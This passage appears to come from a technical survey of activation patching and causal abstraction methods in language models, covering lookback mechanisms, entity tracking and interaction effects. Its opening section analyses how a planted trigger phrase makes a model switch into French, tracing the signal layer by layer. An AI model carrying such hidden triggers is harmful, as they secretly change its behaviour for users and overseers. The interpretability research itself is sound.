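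The researchers measured the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens, and ran causal tracing with noise on the trigger's embeddings. Heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information about the trigger at the last position. No single head recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%. The MLP in the final layer recovered about 62% by itself.

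Scanning the components between these two stages reveals little. Restoring any one of the MLP layers from 5 to 30 made the output 5% to 20% less French. Kulumba and colleagues attribute these negative values to the mismatch between a clean MLP output and the corrupted stream around it, and don't think these layers suppress French. They write that no component in the middle layers contributes positively, but in their own measurements, attention in layer 17 recovered 22% on average. That value varied widely between prompts, and zeroing the layer's attention removed little of the effect.

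The signal is nevertheless present at every layer. Corrupting the residual stream at the last position, at any single layer, removed the switch to French. This is expected at the last layers, because the model computes its output from this vector, and at the first layers, because this position also holds the trigger's last token. The result is more informative at the middle layers. Later heads could in principle read the trigger again from its other tokens, but the result indicates that they don't do so to any useful extent.

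Probes trained to tell French from English also failed to detect the signal. They classified natural French correctly at every layer but labelled the triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal lies in directions unrelated to the model's usual representation of French. But they rely mainly on the interventions, because in many of those layers they could not find a stable "French direction" to compare the signal with.

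Some of the results depended on how the trigger was corrupted. Noise often made the model produce garbage, such as repeated characters or fragments of code, so the researchers repeated the main tests with the trigger replaced by common English words. Most results barely changed, but restoring the last position at layer 3 now recovered 47% of the effect, up from 1%. With noise at the other trigger positions, the heads in layers 4 to 7 had no usable input, so even a clean vector at the last position could not make the model produce French again.

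## Finding out what information a pathway carries

Kulumba and colleagues could follow the trigger's signal through every layer of the language-switching model, but they could not decode it with probes. Path patching can likewise show where a signal travels without showing what information it carries. If patching a head changes the answer from "London" to "Bern", the head may be carrying the word "Bern", the country Switzerland, or a pointer to some other place in the prompt. To tell these apart, researchers look for pairs of prompts on which each possibility would produce a different answer after patching.

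*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) gives a simple case in which Gemma-2-27B has to continue lists such as "Shanghai, Beijing. Busan, Seoul. Birmingham,", where each city is followed by its country's capital. A second kind of list pairs each university with its country's telephone code, and the last entry might be a Swiss university. The researchers copied the output of two heads in layer 24 from the second kind of prompt into the first. The model should then favour a telephone code if these heads carry the finished answer, or "Bern", which is the right answer to neither prompt, if they carry the country. In one such experiment, the capital of the other prompt's country usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands before the patch. Afterwards it was in the top ten at least 73% of the time and in first place more than 40% of the time. The heads therefore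 seem to carry the country, which later components turn into the kind of answer the list calls for.

### Swapping one variable of an algorithm

An experiment of this kind is called an *interchange intervention*. Researchers first write their hypothesis as a small algorithm with named variables, and choose a part of the network that they think holds one of them. They then take two prompts, a *base* and a *donor*. To get a predicted answer, they run the algorithm on the base prompt with that variable set to its value for the donor prompt. They then patch the chosen part's activations from the donor run into the base run and check whether the network gives the predicted answer. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the proportion of prompt pairs on which it does.

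Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about four shapes. The answer is "true" if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. One possible algorithm computes whether the first pair matches ($Y_1$) and whether the second pair matches ($Y_2$), then checks whether $Y_1 = Y_2$.

| Run | First pair | Second pair | $Y_1$ | $Y_2$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
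| Base | pentagon, pentagon | triangle, square | true | false | false |
| Donor | square, pentagon | triangle, triangle | false | true | false |
| Base with the donor's $Y_2$ | pentagon, pentagon | triangle, square | true | true | true |

Both ordinary runs end in "false", so a patch that only copied the donor's answer could not produce "true". Agreement on such a pair is therefore better evidence than an output that moves towards the donor's. However, IIA is only the share of answers that agree, so an IIA of 90% doesn't mean that the patched part carries 90% of the total effect.

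The theory behind the method is called *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if every intervention on the algorithm's variables changes the answer in the same way as the matching intervention on the network. Mapping the network to the algorithm involves ignoring some neurons, grouping others into variables, and grouping their activations into a few values such as "true" and "false". Mediation analysis is a special case in which the algorithm is a chain from input to mediator to output. The chain is exact if patching the mediator alone reproduces the whole effect of changing the prompt, so that PIE equals the total effect. IIA measures how closely a trained network matches an algorithm, since the match is rarely perfect.

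### Learning which directions to swap

Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand in which four neurons hold $Y_1$ and four others hold $Y_2$. In a trained network, a variable is more likely to be spread over many neurons that also hold other things. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger and others introduced in an earlier paper, looks for the right directions by training. If $h$ is the activation vector, DAS learns an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates $h$ into new coordinates, and swaps only the first $k$ of them:

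$$h_{\text{new}} = R^\top\big(P R\, h_{\text{donor}} + (I - P) R\, h_{\text{base}}\big).$$

Here $P$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The researcher chooses $k$ before training. Gradient descent then adjusts $R$, but not the network's weights, to make the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible. The researcher measures the final IIA on pairs not used in training.

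$R$ is trained only to produce the predicted answers, so a high IIA shows that swapping those directions gives those answers, but the network may not use the directions in its ordinary runs. A subspace swap can also produce the predicted answers through the wrong pathway (see "When the patched state is one the model never reaches").

### The lookback mechanism

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out a whole algorithm in this way, mainly for the 80-layer Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The prompt explains that characters know only about what they do or see. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains. The model got 95.2% of these questions right, and 92.3%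 when the story also stated who could see whom. Many smaller models could barely do the task (Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 34.9% and 8.5%). Each patching experiment used 80 examples that the model answered correctly.

The proposed algorithm relies on *ordering IDs*, which record whether a character, object or drink came first or second in the story, and on a step called a *lookback*. In a lookback, the model copies a piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the *address*, is stored at an earlier token alongside some content, the *payload*. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to a later token. To retrieve the payload, an attention head turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key. The two match, so the head attends to the earlier token and copies the payload to the later one.

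Answering a question takes two lookbacks:

1. **Binding lookback.** The token "coffee" holds the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup as its address, and its own ordering ID as the payload. The question supplies a pointer, "second character, second object", which retrieves the payload "second drink".
2. **Answer lookback.** "Second drink" now serves as the pointer, and retrieves the word "coffee".

To test the second step, the researchers used a donor story that reverses the order of the characters and objects and changes the drinks. Carla and her cup come first, and the cup contains tea. They patched the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, a colon. The answer should become "tea" if that token already holds the retrieved word, but "beer" if it holds only a pointer, because the pointer now means "first drink" and the first drink in the base story is beer. "Beer" is the wrong answer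 to both stories, so there would be no reason to expect it if the model simply moved the right word to the end of the prompt. The model consistently answered "beer" when the patch was in layers 34 to 52. When the patch was after layer 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 cases.

For the addresses, the donor story had the same two sentences in reverse order. The researchers replaced each drink's vector with the same drink's vector from the donor story. Since the words are identical, this can only have changed information about order and binding. In layers 33 to 38, the replacement switched the answer to the other drink.

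The algorithm also predicts when a patch should have no effect. If researchers swap the ordering IDs where they originate, at the characters and objects, the pointer and the address both change but still match, so the answer should stay the same. If they also freeze the drink tokens, which hold the addresses, only the pointer changes and the answer should switch. Both predictions held. An ordinary causal trace of the characters and objects would not have revealed their role, because the effects on the two copies cancel.

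| Information | Where | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering IDs of the character and object | the character and object tokens | 20–34 |
| Address, with the drink's ordering ID as payload | the drink tokens | 33–38 |
| Pointer to the right drink | the last token | 34–52 |
| The drink itself | the last token | after 56 |

Another lookback handles sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." Prakash and colleagues patched in a version of the story where one character can see the other's actions, which should change the answer from "unknown" to a drink. Patching the sentence about visibility worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. In layers 24 to 31, neither patch worked alone, but the two together did. They explain this as an address in one place and a pointer in the other, which have to match. This is the AND gate from the section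 on interactions, and here it is part of how the model normally works. They are less sure what this lookback retrieves, but suspect it is the ordering ID of the character being watched.

Swapping whole residual vectors gave similar results in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. On BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories, the pointer and the answer appeared in nearly the same layers of the 70B model as they did with the original stories. But the subspaces that carried them were significantly different, even though the information seemed to play the same role. A subspace found with one kind of prompt may therefore be the wrong one to patch when using another kind. The original stories contain only two characters and two drinks, so "second" and "last" mean the same thing.

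### Updating a state or assembling it when the question comes

Nothing in these stories is moved or removed later. If objects did change boxes, a model could update its record of the boxes after each sentence, or it could leave the earlier information unchanged and work out the answer when it reaches the question. The first strategy requires a record of every box, because a transformer processes the story before it sees the question.

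*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* looked for such a record in stories that put objects into seven boxes, remove them or move them between boxes. At the end of a prompt such as "Box 1 contains the", linear probes on CodeLlama-13B could tell whether an object was in Box 1 with nearly 90% accuracy (chance was about 50%). Probes for which box each object was in were right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the story (chance was about 12%). If the model worked through the changes one by one as it went up the layers, earlier states of the box should have been easiest to decode in earlier layers, but they weren't. Both negative results come from linear probes, so the model could still hold the information in a form that such probes can't read.

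The evidence about removal is stronger because the researchers intervened. "Remove the jar from Box 2" seems to put a "removed" tag on the jar, which later makes the model less likely to name it. Probes could read the tag at both the object and the box number, slightly better at the box number. But erasing it at the box number had no effect, while erasing it at the object made the model name the jar again. The tag the model uses therefore marks the jar as removed from every box, not just Box 2.

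This predicts specific mistakes on ordinary, unpatched prompts. When the hat was in Box 3 and the story said to remove it from Box 0, CodeLlama-13B wrongly omitted it from Box 3 in 84% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. When two boxes each contained a pill and the story removed one, CodeLlama-13B also omitted the other pill in 56% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 27%. When the story put a removed object into another box, CodeLlama-13B made errors in 62% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 1%. Erasing the tag in a single layer corrected most of the first two kinds of mistake. It helped less when the object had been put into another box, probably because the model must also get the order of the two events right.

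*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studies how models keep track of swaps, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. In an example story, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and the contents of R and S are then swapped. The model should answer "sock" when asked about Box R. Interchange interventions showed that information about the sock travels directly from its first mention to the end of the prompt, while information about the boxes affects the answer only from the swap sentence onwards. The model thus seems to leave "sock" bound to Box S and look up Box S when asked about Box R.

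Oh and Demberg tested whether the model had already built the new arrangement by patching the full stop after the swap sentence and asking about each box. This mainly affected the answer for one box. Patching the colon at the end of the prompt had a larger effect, and it affected the answers for all three boxes. Some information about the swap is therefore available before the question, but apparently not the complete new arrangement.

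A circuit of 38 of the model's 672 heads, found with path patching, answered 89% of the questions correctly when the other heads were ablated. The full model scored 100%, and random sets of 38 heads scored 34%. One group of heads in the circuit appears to determine which location the circuit reads from. Patching in this group's attention patterns from a prompt that required the other location raised the logit of the object at that location in the base prompt by 6.79. When the donor prompt instead had different objects in the same locations, the logit of the donor's object rose by only 0.26. This small increase is only weak evidence that the group doesn't carry the object's identity, since attention weights can only retrieve what is in the base prompt.

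Oh and Demberg ran a better test by changing the queries and keys of these heads. They estimated the average difference between the vectors for two binding IDs, which play a similar role to ordering IDs. Adding this difference to the query made the heads switch their main attention to the other location in 47% of cases. Shifting the matching keys as well reduced this to 12%, close to the 6% for a random shift. This is how a pointer that has to match an address would behave. But in two Llama models, shifting the keys as well did not cancel the effect, and most of the binding information seemed to be in the keys, so the two model families may implement the same strategy differently.

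Oh and Demberg point out that the two studies agree on the main question, since neither found a full record that the model updates after every sentence. Even when information is "assembled at the query", the model prepares some of it in advance. Llama binds each drink to its character and object before the question, CodeLlama tags removed objects, and Gemma holds some information about the swap.

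The studies differ more on what happens at the end of the prompt. The study of removals found that the model gathers the relevant information in parallel, whereas in Oh and Demberg's circuit some heads find the right box before others retrieve the object. These findings are compatible because a single lookup can take several steps even if the model never works through the story's events in order. Neither study tested a long series of swaps that all affect the answer. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* cites work in which small models trained on sequences of permutations combine the changes layer by layer. The paper's own stories name each object they move, which may make step-by-step updating unnecessary.

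### When the route does not carry what the probes find

The digit-extraction experiment from the first section was in effect an interchange intervention. It showed that the output positions do not read the quotient $N/B^D$ from the token that holds $D$, although probes could decode it there. Darade and Thorat also tested when the output positions read from this token by blocking these reads in selected layers of their ten-layer networks, numbered 0 to 9. Accuracy on held-out questions was 99.83% with no reads blocked, 91% with reads blocked in layers 2 to 9, and 35% with reads blocked in layers 1 to 9. The output positions therefore rely heavily on a very early read, while the quotient is easiest to decode from the token's state after that read.

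A search for the attention routes that matter found a circuit that uses about a fifth of the possible connections and has 93.4% accuracy. In this circuit, $N$, $B$ and $D$ reach the output positions by mostly separate routes. Three networks trained from different random starting points shared 17 of the 18 routes found in any of them, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. How the output positions combine the three numbers is still unknown.

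### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

In the digit experiment, the researchers patched the vectors that the output positions read, without first searching for a subspace that would work. A method that learns what to swap can be much harder to prove wrong. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, replaced the rotation in DAS with an arbitrary invertible function, called an *alignment map*. They proved that with no limit on the map's complexity, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, under four further assumptions:

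- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps in order.

This is because a hidden state then contains everything about the prompt that produced it. A complicated enough function can recover both prompts, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and return a hidden state that makes the network give that answer. The alignment map does the computation, and the network only turns the result into an output.

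Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps, using invertible neural networks, and found that the problem also arises in practice. On the Mary-and-John task, they used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and tested an algorithm with one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. IIA reached 100% in models with random weights, which can't do the task and so fall outside the theorem. In the shapes task, IIA with rotations dropped in the third layer of a trained network, which would suggest that the variables are harder to find there. The drop disappeared with the more flexible maps, so the apparent location of a variable can depend on the kind of map the researcher allows.

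One answer to this is to test whether the map generalises. The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, and when Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that were not in its training data, its IIA was low. Good results on new names, templates and tasks are therefore better evidence than good results on more examples of the same kind.

Another answer is to allow only linear maps, as DAS does. In the 410-million-parameter model, the IIA of a linear map rose during training roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, and only the fully trained model came close to 100%. Sutter and colleagues say that this intuitively favours linear maps, but that they cannot justify the intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Restricting the map can cause the opposite error, missing a concept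 that the network does store. Geiger and colleagues leave the choice of map open, because rotations are enough only if networks store concepts as linear directions, and some simple recurrent networks appear not to. Researchers never settled a similar dispute over how complex a probe may be.

The objection is weak against the main lookback experiments, which swapped whole residual vectors and so had no map to train. In their finer experiments, Prakash and colleagues learned which directions to swap, but they could choose only from a fixed list, and they validated the choice on 80 further examples. But swapping a whole vector moves everything stored at that token. The answer "beer" shows that the last token carries something that works as a pointer to the first drink, but it doesn't establish that the pointer is an ordering ID or rule out a different algorithm that predicts the same answers.

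## When a component's effect depends on the rest of the network

In the Llama stories where one character can watch another, a researcher who patched one location at a time would have concluded that neither the address nor the pointer mattered in some layers. Treating a patching score as a component's own contribution assumes that the component has the same effect regardless of the activations in the rest of the network. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested this assumption by measuring the interaction (INT), the noising effect minus the denoising effect, for every attention head in several language models.

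### What makes an interaction large

Their bound on INT follows from an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^\top\, \bar H\, \delta_B .$$

As before, $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are the changes in the mediator and its bypass. $\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian), averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs. Suppose the output is $z^2$, the mediator goes from 0 to 1, and the bypass goes from 0 to 3. The second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the interaction is $1 \times 2 \times 3 = 6$. Computing it from the four runs gives the same result, $16 - 1 - 9 + 0 = 6$. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) derives a similar expression for two connections that feed the same component.

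INT is zero if changing the prompt leaves either the mediator or the bypass unchanged, or if their effects are additive. Otherwise, if the curvature is roughly constant, INT should grow in proportion to the change in the mediator. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested this on six heads in the Mary-and-John task by moving each head's patched value gradually from clean to corrupted. The average interaction grew roughly linearly. A unit that switched on at a threshold would produce a bend, although averaging over many prompts could smooth it out.

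Toy models rarely show interactions because the effects of their components usually add. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, which gives researchers a network whose algorithm they already know. It stores each program variable in its own directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. So patching one variable can produce an interaction only if a later operation combines it with something else that changed, for example by comparing two counts. In 99 of the 129 compiled programs in InterpBench, a collection for testing circuit-discovery methods, every interaction was below $10^{-5}$. In the other 30, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching the mediator changed the output. A discovery method can therefore do well on such a benchmark without having to handle the interactions that occur in trained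 models.

### Two rankings of the same heads

If interactions were negligible, noising and denoising would rank the heads in the same order. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the heads by average NIE and by average PIE, then computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Task | Change to the prompt | Model | Correlation |
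|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | one word, singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Mary and John | names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | Vig and colleagues' prompts | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Later year ("from 1732 to 17") | last two digits of the first year become 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Mary and John | three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Mary and John | three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
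| Later year | last two digits of the first year become 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

They attribute the differences between tasks to how similar the two prompts are. Similar prompts make $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ small, which makes INT small too. This could also explain why Vig and colleagues found NIE and PIE nearly equal for attention heads when the sentences differed only in "she" or "he".

Similarity may not fully explain the 0.919 for swapped names. If the dataset contains such pairs equally often in both directions, interactions cancel out, and the average NIE and PIE would agree even if the two differed widely on every prompt. The same could be true of subject–verb agreement if the prompts go in both directions.

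Low correlations can also mislead, because most heads have very little effect. With unrelated names, 111 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small have an average PIE between −0.012 and 0.020, so most of the ranking depends on differences of hundredths of a logit. The heads with large effects are more informative.

### What each ranking misses

Vaidvanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of Mary-and-John prompts with three unrelated names in the corrupted version. These are some of the results, in logits, with each head's rank among all 144 in brackets:

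| Head | Type | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name-mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | name-mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | backup name-mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| 3.0 | duplicate-token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |
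| 10.7 | negative name-mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

Inserting the clean output of head 9.9 into the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than for any other head, but corrupting the same head in the clean run lowers it by only 0.294. Corrupting head 9.6, a name mover, makes the model slightly better at the task, so this head would rank among the most harmful in a noising study. Earlier path patching results showed that head 9.6 strongly supports the right answer, but that experiment measured its direct effect on the logits, with the other heads frozen.

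When the other heads' activations can change, they make up for much of the loss of a name mover. Part of this compensation comes from head 10.7, a negative name mover. Corrupting this head normally raises the logit difference by 1.25, but after Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated all three name movers, corrupting it lowered the logit difference by 0.27. This change of about 1.5 logits is larger than the change they measured for any backup head. In the corrupted run, head 10.7 probably can't oppose head 9.9 in the same way, because the prompt contains no "Mary" for it to attend to.

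Denoising misses a different part of the circuit. Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads help the model work out which name to avoid. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name and contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so redirecting attention can't bring either name to the output. Restoring one of these heads therefore has almost no effect. The published circuit has 26 heads, and the top 26 heads under noising include all nine of these, while the top 26 under denoising include only head 5.5. The pattern reverses for the four backup heads that behave most like name movers, which rank between 4 and 12 by PIE but between 15 and 128 by NIE.

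The sign of INT separates only some of these groups. Name movers and the backup heads that resemble them have negative interactions. Induction heads support the right answer and negative name movers oppose it, but both have positive interactions, so telling them apart also requires PIE. These values are averages over prompts, and for 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of PIE across prompts is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

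Choosing more similar prompts reduces the interaction, but it can also prevent noising from detecting some heads. With swapped names, none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 under noising, not even head 5.5, which ranks second with unrelated names. If the swap exchanges the names throughout the sentence, the repeated name stays in the same position, so a head that mainly carries information about this position has nearly the same output in both runs.

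### Patching several components at once

Researchers usually rank single components and then ablate a whole set of them. For two components $A$ and $B$, Vaidvanathan and colleagues define the *cross-interaction* as

$$\mathrm{xINT}(A,B) = \mathrm{NIE}(\{A,B\}) - \mathrm{NIE}(A) - \mathrm{NIE}(B).$$

The interaction between two components is the change in either one's noising effect once the other has been ablated. If it is negative, each component matters less without the other, and if it is positive, each matters more. For a larger set, the joint effect is the sum of the single effects plus one interaction term for every pair, triple and larger subset. The 26 heads of the circuit therefore have about 67 million interaction terms, and a single-head scan measures none of them.

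Ablating the 26 circuit heads together lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, and did less damage than ablating the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) had similarly found that removing all of the model's edges did less damage than removing only the circuit's edges, both on this task and on the one about years. The 118 heads outside the circuit account for the difference. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 if the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 if the circuit is also ablated. The cross-interaction between the two sets is −2.52.

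Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that the outside heads help the model when the circuit is present and push towards the wrong name when it is absent. This pattern could arise without any head changing how it works. Suppose $A$ only passes a number to $B$, and $B$ writes it to the output. Ablating either one removes the number from the output, and ablating both removes nothing more. The cross-interaction is then negative even though the chain is linear. In any linear network, the cross-interaction between an earlier and a later component is minus the part of the earlier one's effect that passes through the later one. The outside heads may therefore feed useful information to the circuit while their direct contributions to the output favour the wrong name. Single-head INT doesn't have this ambiguity, because the mediator and its bypass meet at the same point in the residual stream. In a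 linear network, INT is always zero.

The same reasoning applies to the S-inhibition heads. They read the signals of the duplicate-token and induction heads, which in turn rely on the previous-token heads. All 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with one of these earlier heads had a negative cross-interaction, the largest being −0.503. A chain of dependent heads would produce this pattern with or without nonlinearity.

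Backup heads turned out to be of more than one kind. Four resemble name movers, and their negative INT suggests that they duplicate the name movers' work. If so, they should matter more once the name movers are ablated, but when the researchers did this, the effects of three of them (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) hardly changed. The effect of head 10.2, whose INT is only −0.07, grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. A head's own INT therefore doesn't identify the heads it can stand in for. To find them, researchers have to ablate the suspected primary heads and remeasure its effect. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that the change in a head's effect after such a removal is exactly the sum of all its interactions with the removed set ("When later components compensate for an ablation").

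MLP layers interact too. On the task about years, ablating MLP layer 1 of GPT-2 small lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. Earlier research had described the first MLP layers mostly as a chain, in which case the joint drop would have been smaller than the sum, so layer 2 seems to partly overlap with layer 1. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) also found clear differences between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, though only on a handful of prompts.

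The interaction between two components can depend on other components. One example is a function of three binary inputs that is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The interaction between the first two inputs is −2 when the third is 0 and +2 when the third is 1. Averaged over the third input, it is zero, even though each input's effect depends entirely on the other two. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, use this example to argue against summarising a pair by one signed number. They recommend separately reporting *synergy*, how far two components can add to each other's effect, and *redundancy*, how far they can replace each other.

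They took ten heads from the Mary-and-John circuit and tested all 1,024 combinations of intact and ablated heads. Synergy was strongest between the induction head and the S-inhibition heads, averaging 0.383 logits, with almost no redundancy. The duplicate-token head and the induction head had redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy, which fits their similar roles. Pairs of name movers showed both synergy (0.272) and redundancy (0.165), so two heads can reinforce or replace each other depending on which other heads are intact. Previous-token head 4.11 had a single-head score of −0.02, but it added 0.44 to the logit difference under the best combination of the other nine heads.

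### Two lines in a plane

Data from patching heads one at a time may fit several accounts of how those heads combine. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) worked out which accounts researchers can't distinguish using such data.

Suppose head $A$ feeds head $B$, and two numbers, $a$ and $b$, summarise their outputs. Each state of the two heads is a point in a plane. Patching $A$ changes $a$ and lets $B$ recompute. If the connection is linear, the resulting points lie on a line $b = ma + c$. Patching $B$ leaves $a$ at its clean value $a_0$, so the resulting points lie on the vertical line $a = a_0$. Single patches therefore produce states on only these two lines, however many prompts supply the replacement values.

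The product

$$g(a,b) = (a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

is zero on both lines. If some formula for the output fits all the single-patch data, the same formula plus any multiple of $g$ fits equally well. For example, let $a_0 = c = 0$ and $m = 1$, and compare the outputs $a + b$ and $a + b + a(b - a)$. Patching $A$ to 1 makes $b = 1$ and both formulas give 2. Patching $B$ to 1 leaves $a = 0$ and both give 1. But if we hold $a$ at 1 and move $b$ from 0 to 2, the output rises by 2 under the first formula and by 4 under the second. The formulas agree on every single patch and disagree about how much $B$ matters once $A$ has changed.

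Single patches leave more undetermined as the number of components grows. A cubic polynomial in $a$ and $b$ has ten coefficients. Each line provides at most four independent constraints, and the lines share the clean point, so single patches fix seven combinations of coefficients and leave 30% of the coefficient space undetermined. With five components, 71.4% is undetermined.

Fewer interactions can go undetected by single patches when the connection between $A$ and $B$ is curved. If a normalisation step carries $A$'s output to $B$, only polynomials of degree five or more can be zero everywhere that single patches reach, and with a softmax no nonzero polynomial can. These results concern idealised connections between two numbers, whereas in real networks the points scatter around any line or curve. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, Kadu and colleagues found that single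 patches could in principle detect every cubic interaction, but often could detect the one predicted by $g$ only weakly. In 171 of the runs, the mean square of that predicted interaction was more than ten times larger on states with both sites patched than with one. This measures how visible such an interaction would be if it existed, and doesn't show that the models have one.

### The four-point transport contrast

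To find out whether a head's effect carries over when an earlier head changes, one has to run the missing combinations. Let $Y(u,v)$ be the logit difference with the output of $A$ set to $u$ and the output of $B$ set to $v$, and let $u_0$ and $v_0$ be their clean outputs. Kadu and colleagues call

$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,v_0) - Y(u_0,v) + Y(u_0,v_0)$$

the *transport contrast*. It has the same form as INT, with one earlier head in place of the whole bypass. If $T$ is zero, changing $B$ from $v_0$ to $v$ has the same effect whether $A$ is at $u$ or at $u_0$. Patching one head at a time gives the last two terms but generally neither of the first two. Patching $A$ alone doesn't give $Y(u,v_0)$, because $B$ recomputes.

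They measured $T$ in GPT-2 small for each of the four S-inhibition heads paired with each of the three name movers. Using three prompts gave 36 cases, 31 of which had a usable signal, and they tested 256 pairs of replacement outputs in each of those 31. In the median case, the root mean square of $T$ was 0.00709 logits, or 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect. But the largest contrast within a case was typically 17.4% of that effect, and none exceeded about 0.30 logits.

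Fitting a model to the single-patch data would not have revealed this. Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic polynomial to those data and used it to predict $T$. Its typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for always predicting zero.

They then preregistered a replication with 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. The median contrast had to be below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the range of the name mover's effect across all the replacement values. All eight templates met both criteria. They had chosen the limits after seeing the first results, and 0.10 logits is more than ten times the original median, so the relative limit is the better test. It is also looser than it sounds, because 1% of the range was about 6.5% of the typical effect in the first experiment.

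A comparison with four control heads, which have no known role in the task, remained unresolved because most of their contrasts were too small to distinguish reliably from numerical noise. Only 111 of 268 exceeded ten times the noise level, compared with all 281 for the S-inhibition heads. Kadu and colleagues still call the result exploratory because their plan required every criterion to pass. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, since the control heads are in layers 0 to 3 and the S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8.

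### Why both results can be right

The INT and transport experiments change different things around the name mover, which may explain why head 9.9 has an interaction of −2.281 even though name-mover effects carry over to within 2.62%. The INT experiment switches the whole bypass to a prompt with three other names. The transport contrast changes only one S-inhibition head, and the rest of the network starts from the clean prompt. By the curvature formula, a smaller change around the head should usually produce a smaller interaction.

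The percentages also refer to different scales. In the transport experiment, a name mover's typical effect was 0.322 logits, close to the 0.294 that noising gives for head 9.9. So a name mover contributes around 0.3 logits when the rest of the network runs on the clean prompt, and still does after one S-inhibition head changes. When the network runs on three unrelated names, head 9.9 contributes 2.6 logits.

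Forcing the name mover's output also removes the main way S-inhibition heads influence it, which is through its query. The transport contrast tests only whether the later network combines two given outputs additively. For this pair of heads, the two pairwise measures are related exactly:

$$\mathrm{xINT}(A,B) = -T - \big[\,Y(u,v_0) - Y(u,v_{\mathrm{rec}})\,\big],$$

where $v_{\mathrm{rec}}$ is what the name mover writes when it recomputes after the S-inhibition head has changed. The bracket is the loss caused by that recomputation. If $T$ is close to zero, the cross-interaction is almost entirely this loss, so it reflects a connection between the heads and not a departure from additivity.

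| Measure | What changes around the component | Can be non-zero in a linear network? |
|---|---|---|
| INT | the whole bypass | no |
| xINT | another component, with later components recomputing | yes, if one feeds the other |
| Transport contrast | one earlier head, with both outputs forced | no |

The small transport contrasts give the fixed-regime assumption limited support. GPT-2 small seems to process these patched outputs nearly additively after the name mover, at least on the tested states. However, the large INT of head 9.9 shows that the later network does not respond to the head's output in one fixed, linear way on both prompts. Patching results from one background can therefore be reliable for small changes to that background but badly wrong for a different prompt.

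### Reporting the interaction

Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow a view from epidemiology in proposing to report INT as a diagnostic, rather than look for a measure that removes the interaction. They argue that using PIE alone replaces one set of missed heads with another.

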